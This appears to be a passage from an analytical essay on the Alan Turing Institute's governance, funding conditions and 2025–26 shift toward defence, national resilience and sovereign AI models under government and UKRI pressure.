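The panel finished its report on 20 December 2023, so the deadlines were tight on paper. The conditions were less strict than they sound, because in one passage the panel allowed EPSRC to release money once there was a clear timeline for meeting them. It also said the new constitution should "preferably" be in place before any new core award.

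The financial plan was necessary because the panel could not work out how the Turing had used its core grant. The auditors who examined its grants gave only "limited assurance". Staff had not filled in timesheets consistently, so the Turing could not show that the salaries it charged to UKRI projects matched the hours people had worked. The auditors also criticised its flat rate for overheads, which EPSRC had agreed to as a stopgap, and its cash accounting for core spending, which had resulted from EPSRC's own guidance.

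The panel blamed EPSRC more directly for paying the core grant one year at a time over the previous couple of years. The Turing could not plan far ahead or start a multi-year programme without serious financial risk. The panel called yearly funding "detrimental" and asked for a settlement of at least five years. It also advised UKRI not to reuse the Turing's founding model without understanding the consequences.

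The review set the minimum funding at £15 million a year, or £75 million over five years, to cover rent, management and part of the research. EPSRC was already paying this amount. By the time EPSRC published the review, the Chancellor had announced £100 million, according to UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. Over five years, that is £20 million a year, a third more than the minimum. This was generous given the review's criticisms, and it was announced before the governance deadline.

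The panel thought core funding would not and should not cover all of the Turing's work, even with the larger grant, and expected the institute to attract more money from elsewhere. Its main sources of other income were companies, government departments and research competitions, so the funding model pushed it towards the conflicts the panel wanted it to avoid.

### What changed

Jean Innes, who succeeded Smith as chief executive, wrote in her response to the review that the Turing had "significantly updated and streamlined" its constitutional documents, as EPSRC and the panel required. If so, it met the most important condition about nine months early. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024) reported the change based on her statement. Innes did not mention the vetoes, and Chalmers's 2025 essay on Muffett's blog still describes the founding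 universities as holding them, along with most of the seats on the board. Chalmers may have relied on the review's account of the old arrangements. Innes was better placed to know, and a constitution that kept the vetoes would not have satisfied the panel.

Progress on the other conditions is harder to judge. The three plans were due in March 2024. According to EPSRC's minutes, its executives told its council late that month that the Turing's plans matched their own ambitions, subject to a final review of the strategy.

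The panel had also recommended that EPSRC, DSIT and the Turing define the role of the national institute by the same month. According to the minutes, the three were still finalising a partnership statement that also covered the AI Safety Institute. Two years later, in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the funder again asked for clearer focus and stronger governance.

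## The government's demand for a focus on defence and security, 2025–26

In 2026, UKRI asked the Turing for a clearer focus on national resilience, security and defence. Ministers had made almost the same demand in July 2025, when the Turing was already closing projects and its leaders were at odds with the staff.

### Cuts and complaints

Under Turing 2.0 the institute planned to run fewer projects, and by late 2024 it was planning job cuts. At the end of that year 93 employees signed a letter expressing a lack of confidence in its leadership, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. Personnel Today describes what was probably a separate protest, a 2024 letter with about 180 signatures that followed the appointment of four men to senior posts.

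UKRI also received an anonymous whistleblowing complaint, which it passed to the Turing to investigate because the Turing is an independent legal entity. According to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025), the Turing said an independent investigation had found no concerns. Lord Vallance, the science minister, defended UKRI's handling of the complaint in a parliamentary answer headed *Alan Turing Institute*, saying the Turing was responsible for complaints about its own actions. Ministers were more willing to intervene in the choice of research.

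Ministers already had a reason to look at the institute again. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which an outside adviser wrote for the government, recommended that they consider how to realise the institute's full potential, but did not recommend turning the Turing into a defence institute.

Jean Innes, the chief executive, told the Financial Times in March 2025 that she wanted to concentrate on a small number of problems. In April Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, said the Turing would continue 22 of its 104 projects. Jonathan Starck, the chief technology officer, left in May after eight months. In July Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu resigned as directors of the public policy programme, which had produced the 2019 ethics guide. By August the institute had warned about 50 of its more than 400 employees that they were at risk of redundancy.

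### The letter of July 2025

Peter Kyle, then secretary of state at DSIT, wrote to the Turing's chair, Douglas Gurr, in early July. He wanted the institute to put defence, national security and sovereign capabilities first. A sovereign capability is a state's ability to build and run an important technology without depending on foreign suppliers. According to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*, the Turing would have to reorient its other work to support these priorities, and Kyle wanted executives with a suitable background to lead the change.

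The government was planning to spend much more on defence at the time. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, had just committed Britain to a NATO target of spending 5% of national income on defence by 2035, including up to 1.5% on broader security. The BBC asked Downing Street whether money for the Turing would count towards the target. Downing Street replied that the 1.5% would include investments in the resilience of society, which left the possibility open.

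Villegas (2025) reported in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* that Kyle said the Turing should still receive the funding it needed to carry out Turing 2.0. The government would keep its defence and security research funding for the institute at the current level for three years and place more of its own defence staff there. But further investment would depend on the Turing delivering Kyle's vision, and he raised the possibility of reviewing its long-term funding in 2026, well before its five-year, £100 million award ran out.

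He also expected the reforms to make the institute less dependent on government money from 2026–27. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter, because security research has few paying customers apart from governments and their suppliers. A charity that drops health and environmental work also loses some of its best chances of attracting private donors.

Staff described the letter as a threat to withdraw funding. Kyle's wording was milder, but most of the Turing's £45 million income in the year to March 2024 had come from the government, so its trustees could hardly treat his requests as optional.

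### The whistleblowers and the chief executive

In August a group of employees complained anonymously to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* reported that they raised eight issues and accused the leadership of misusing public funds and presiding over a "toxic internal culture". The employees also warned that the institute could collapse if it lost its core grant. Their complaint concerned both Kyle's letter and managers they had distrusted before he wrote it.

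The Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case by early September, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). In March 2026 the Commission issued advice to the trustees.

It was not clear in August how far the Turing meant to comply with Kyle. UnHerd reported on 14 August that Innes and Gurr had told staff they had no plans to alter the institute's focus. The next day the two published a reply to Kyle agreeing to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, which they called their duty at a time of national need. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that they would continue work on health and the environment where it supported the government's missions and suited private and philanthropic funders. Gurr also wrote that defence should not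 be the institute's "sole focus", in a letter quoted in Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*.

Innes announced on 4 September that she would step down once the restructuring was complete. Kyle lost his post in a reshuffle that month, but his successor, Liz Kendall, kept the policy. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that the Turing's leaders allegedly told a staff meeting after Innes's resignation that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. If so, the government had lost interest in the kind of work that the Turing and the Office for AI had done together.

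### The new programme

By the time the Turing announced its new programme in October 2025, it had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects. Girolami's figures in April had implied 82, so a few may have been kept after all or counted differently. The figure of 78 overstates the cuts, since it includes projects that had finished and others that continued elsewhere.

The main addition was a mission to develop AI tools that protect energy, transport and other utilities from cyberattacks. The trustees also asked Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore who had commanded the Royal Air Force's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise them on supporting the government's defence ambitions, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025).

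On 30 October a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would keep the cyber mission from affecting funding for other research. Baroness Lloyd replied on 12 November that health and the environment were still two of the institute's three grand challenges, but made no commitment about their funding.

### The midterm review and the November assessment

UKRI published its midterm review on 2 April 2026. The reviewers found strong foundations and clear evidence of scientific excellence, but judged that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". UKTN's headline, *Alan Turing Institute deemed 'unsatisfactory' in review* (2026), is harsher than the finding because it applies the judgement to the whole institute.

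According to UKRI, the reviewers made five recommendations:

- a single mission, with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger and more transparent governance, and a clearer way of setting priorities
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer engagement with important stakeholders, some of whom should sit on the board
- a framework for value for money, agreed with EPSRC.

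The recommendation on scientific advice is worrying because it implies that the Turing let outside scrutiny lapse while deciding which projects to end. The recommendation of a single mission goes well beyond the advice of the 2023 panel, which had accepted three grand challenges and asked the Turing to explain them better.

UKRI carried out the review and calls it independent, but UKRI is also the Turing's main funder and reports to ministers, who had announced their preferred answer nine months earlier. The findings on value for money may well be right, but the review's choice of mission is weak evidence that Kyle's judgement was correct, because the reviewers assessed how well the Turing matched national needs as the government had already defined them.

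By then, the Turing had chosen George Williamson as its new chief executive, but he had not yet started. Stan (2026) reported in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* that he came from the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies. UKRI committed to helping the Turing write a plan under Williamson by September 2026. The plan would include "critical success factors" for a later independent assessment.

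On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" and thought the institute was on the right trajectory. This was probably the promised assessment, since it came two months after the plan was due. But the article calls it a midterm review, UKRI's name for the exercise in April, and the connection with the plan is unconfirmed. The reported progress is in value for money, only one of the two failings UKRI had identified.

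### The government's argument

Ministers never set out their reasoning in full. Their letters, answers and statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Public money should serve national priorities.
2. A narrow programme achieves more than a broad one.
3. Security and sovereign capability are where a national institute adds most.
4. A funder may press an independent charity to change course.

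Taxpayers provide most of the Turing's funding, and DSIT said it was fair for the government to have "some kind of input" in return. Few of the critics would dispute that public money should serve national priorities. That principle rules out research that benefits only the researchers, but it does not favour defence over health or the environment, which are also national priorities with their own government missions. One employee told Times Higher Education that a national institute should work across such a range because AI can be applied to all of it.

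The evidence for a narrower programme is better. The Turing had 104 projects and a little over 400 employees, or about four people per project, including administrators. According to Parallel Parliament's *Science and Innovation* (2025), the House of Lords heard in May 2025 that the 2023 panel had found the institute spread thinly. Innes and Girolami had reached a similar conclusion before Kyle intervened, so he was pushing the Turing in a direction it had already chosen.

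However, narrowing the Turing's focus has drawbacks for people outside the institute. It had about 65 university partners by 2025, many with no particular strength in security. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, told the Science Media Centre that the change could exclude many researchers, and that the Turing might no longer be seen as the national institute for its field. The 2023 panel had already criticised it for leaving British academics out. There were also claims in September 2025 that universities were threatening legal action over cancelled partnerships. When asked about the claims, Vallance neither confirmed nor denied them and called the changes an internal matter.

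A small programme can still serve many universities if the institute coordinates their work instead of doing it all in-house. Coordination is harder in defence than in most fields because secrecy limits who can take part and what they can publish.

The claim that a national institute adds most in security has some merit. Sensitive projects need security-cleared staff and secure premises, which an ordinary university department does not have, and a charity can bring several universities into such work together. The 2023 panel had singled out the Turing's security centre as a good example of additionality. Kyle applied the same test when he asked for research that companies and single universities could not or would not do.

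Events in 2026 strengthened the case for sovereign capability. In June the American government temporarily blocked foreign access to the most capable models from Anthropic, a leading AI company. Kendall told RUSI, a defence think tank, that Britain needed a "decisive shift" towards domestic investment and greater sovereignty in AI. In October the Council for Science and Technology, the expert panel that EPSRC credits with proposing the Turing, urged ministers to write a sovereignty plan. It warned that without one, Britain risked becoming merely a valuable customer for other countries' AI (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

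But the panel had also praised the Turing's health data laboratory and its work on ethics and standards, so by the same test the institute added something in fields other than security. The ethics work may be harder to replace. The Ministry of Defence has its own research laboratory, and the AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but few bodies outside government combine expertise in AI with a record of advising civil servants on how to use it fairly. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thought the country needed a source of "dispassionate advice" on ethical AI. He did not object to defence research itself, but he called a near-exclusive focus on it a perversion of the Turing's original mission.

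Louis Mosley, who runs the British arm of the software company Palantir, argued for the change more bluntly, telling the BBC that Britain was in an AI arms race and had to put all its resources into staying ahead. Palantir supplies software to the armed forces, so he has a commercial interest in the change. Even if he is right, a research charity of 400 people may not be the best place to put the money.

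The last premise is the most contentious, because funders often attach conditions to grants and a charity can refuse the money. Kyle acknowledged in his letter that the Turing was independent. On this view, he was telling the trustees what the government was willing to fund.

Charity law requires the trustees to make the decision using their own judgement, in the interests of the charity and its purposes. They may not simply follow a funder's instructions, but they may accept its conditions if they conclude that this serves those purposes best. Saving the institute from insolvency could be a good reason to accept. Innes and Gurr called the change their "duty" as the national institute, which sounds more like deference to the government than a judgement about the charity's purposes, though the trustees may have made that judgement in private.

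In practice, an institute that might collapse without its grant has little power to refuse. Kyle also went further than most funders by asking for different leaders. A ministry that pays for the research, places staff in the building and supplies the research problems has a vested interest too, although the 2023 panel was thinking mainly of universities and companies when it asked for an institute free of such interests. The Turing can do good security research on those terms, but it will find it harder to tell the government that a military use of AI is a mistake.

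### Proposals to rebuild or replace it

Some critics thought Kyle had asked for too little. In May 2025, before the letter, Alex Chalmers argued in the essay on Muffett's blog that the partnership with universities was the root of the Turing's problems. He wrote that EPSRC had in effect outsourced the institute. In his view, the Turing was a "virtual institute" and less than the sum of its parts because the academics who became fellows or led its programmes kept their main posts elsewhere. He quoted a senior academic who thought EPSRC had wanted a data science institute without the long-term responsibility of funding and governing one.

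If Chalmers is right, a focus on defence will not solve the Turing's problems, because part-time academics with loyalties elsewhere would be no easier to direct towards security than towards health. His account is less persuasive about the strengths of the model, which the Turing's foreign and industrial partners praised in 2023.

The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, published its own proposals a few weeks after Kyle's letter. It called for replacing the whole board, with priority given to leaders from AI, defence and start-ups, and appointing a chief executive with defence experience, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025). Ben Johnson, who co-wrote the proposals, said the institute had failed to deliver and the country needed a new model.

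This would have been a quicker way to get the focus Kyle wanted, and Williamson's appointment came close to meeting one of the demands. A new board drawn largely from defence and technology companies would have ended the universities' dominance, but it would have brought in the corporate interests that the 2023 panel wanted to keep out. Ministers could not have imposed it because they do not appoint the trustees, and closing the institute by withdrawing its grant would have dispersed the security researchers they wanted to keep. UKRI chose reform in April 2026, with another assessment to follow.

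### The Turing in late 2026

Williamson told the Guardian in October 2026 that he planned to make "national resilience" the main focus, with work ranging from protecting critical systems to detecting disinformation backed by foreign states. National resilience is broader than defence and could include hospitals and flood forecasting if the Turing's leaders and funders wanted it to.

The job advertisements from the same month suggest how they were using that freedom. The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*, which listed nine posts, named the institute's mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI. Health, one of the three grand challenges a year earlier, was missing. An advertisement does not set strategy, and some health projects may continue, but the omission is consistent with the warnings of 2025. However, the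 list still included environmental work and basic research, which does not fit the prediction that defence would take over almost everything.

One of the posts was a permanent job for a distinguished scientist in sovereign language modelling, with a salary of £96,000 to £115,000. The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* lists the job under the fundamental research directorate, not the defence programme. The scientist would lead work on language models, which critics had attacked the Turing for neglecting three years earlier.

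Williamson does not expect to compete with the largest AI companies, whose budgets the Turing cannot match. He wants smaller, nationally owned models that British start-ups could use, so that the country has some AI it can run without anyone's permission. These models would be most useful where guaranteed access matters more than the best performance, such as in running a power network during a diplomatic dispute. They would not replace foreign systems for the hardest tasks.

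The Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security made a related proposal in a November 2026 roadmap, calling for a British open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so no foreign supplier could switch it off.

Training a national model would take computing power that the Turing does not own. According to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), the government has promised more than £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030. The first two machines are at the universities of Cambridge and Bristol, so a national model would depend on the kind of cooperation between universities that the Turing was founded to arrange. An open model would also be hard to reconcile with a security mission, because hostile states could download it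 too. The Turing would have to keep anything trained on sensitive government data separate from the model it gave to start-ups.
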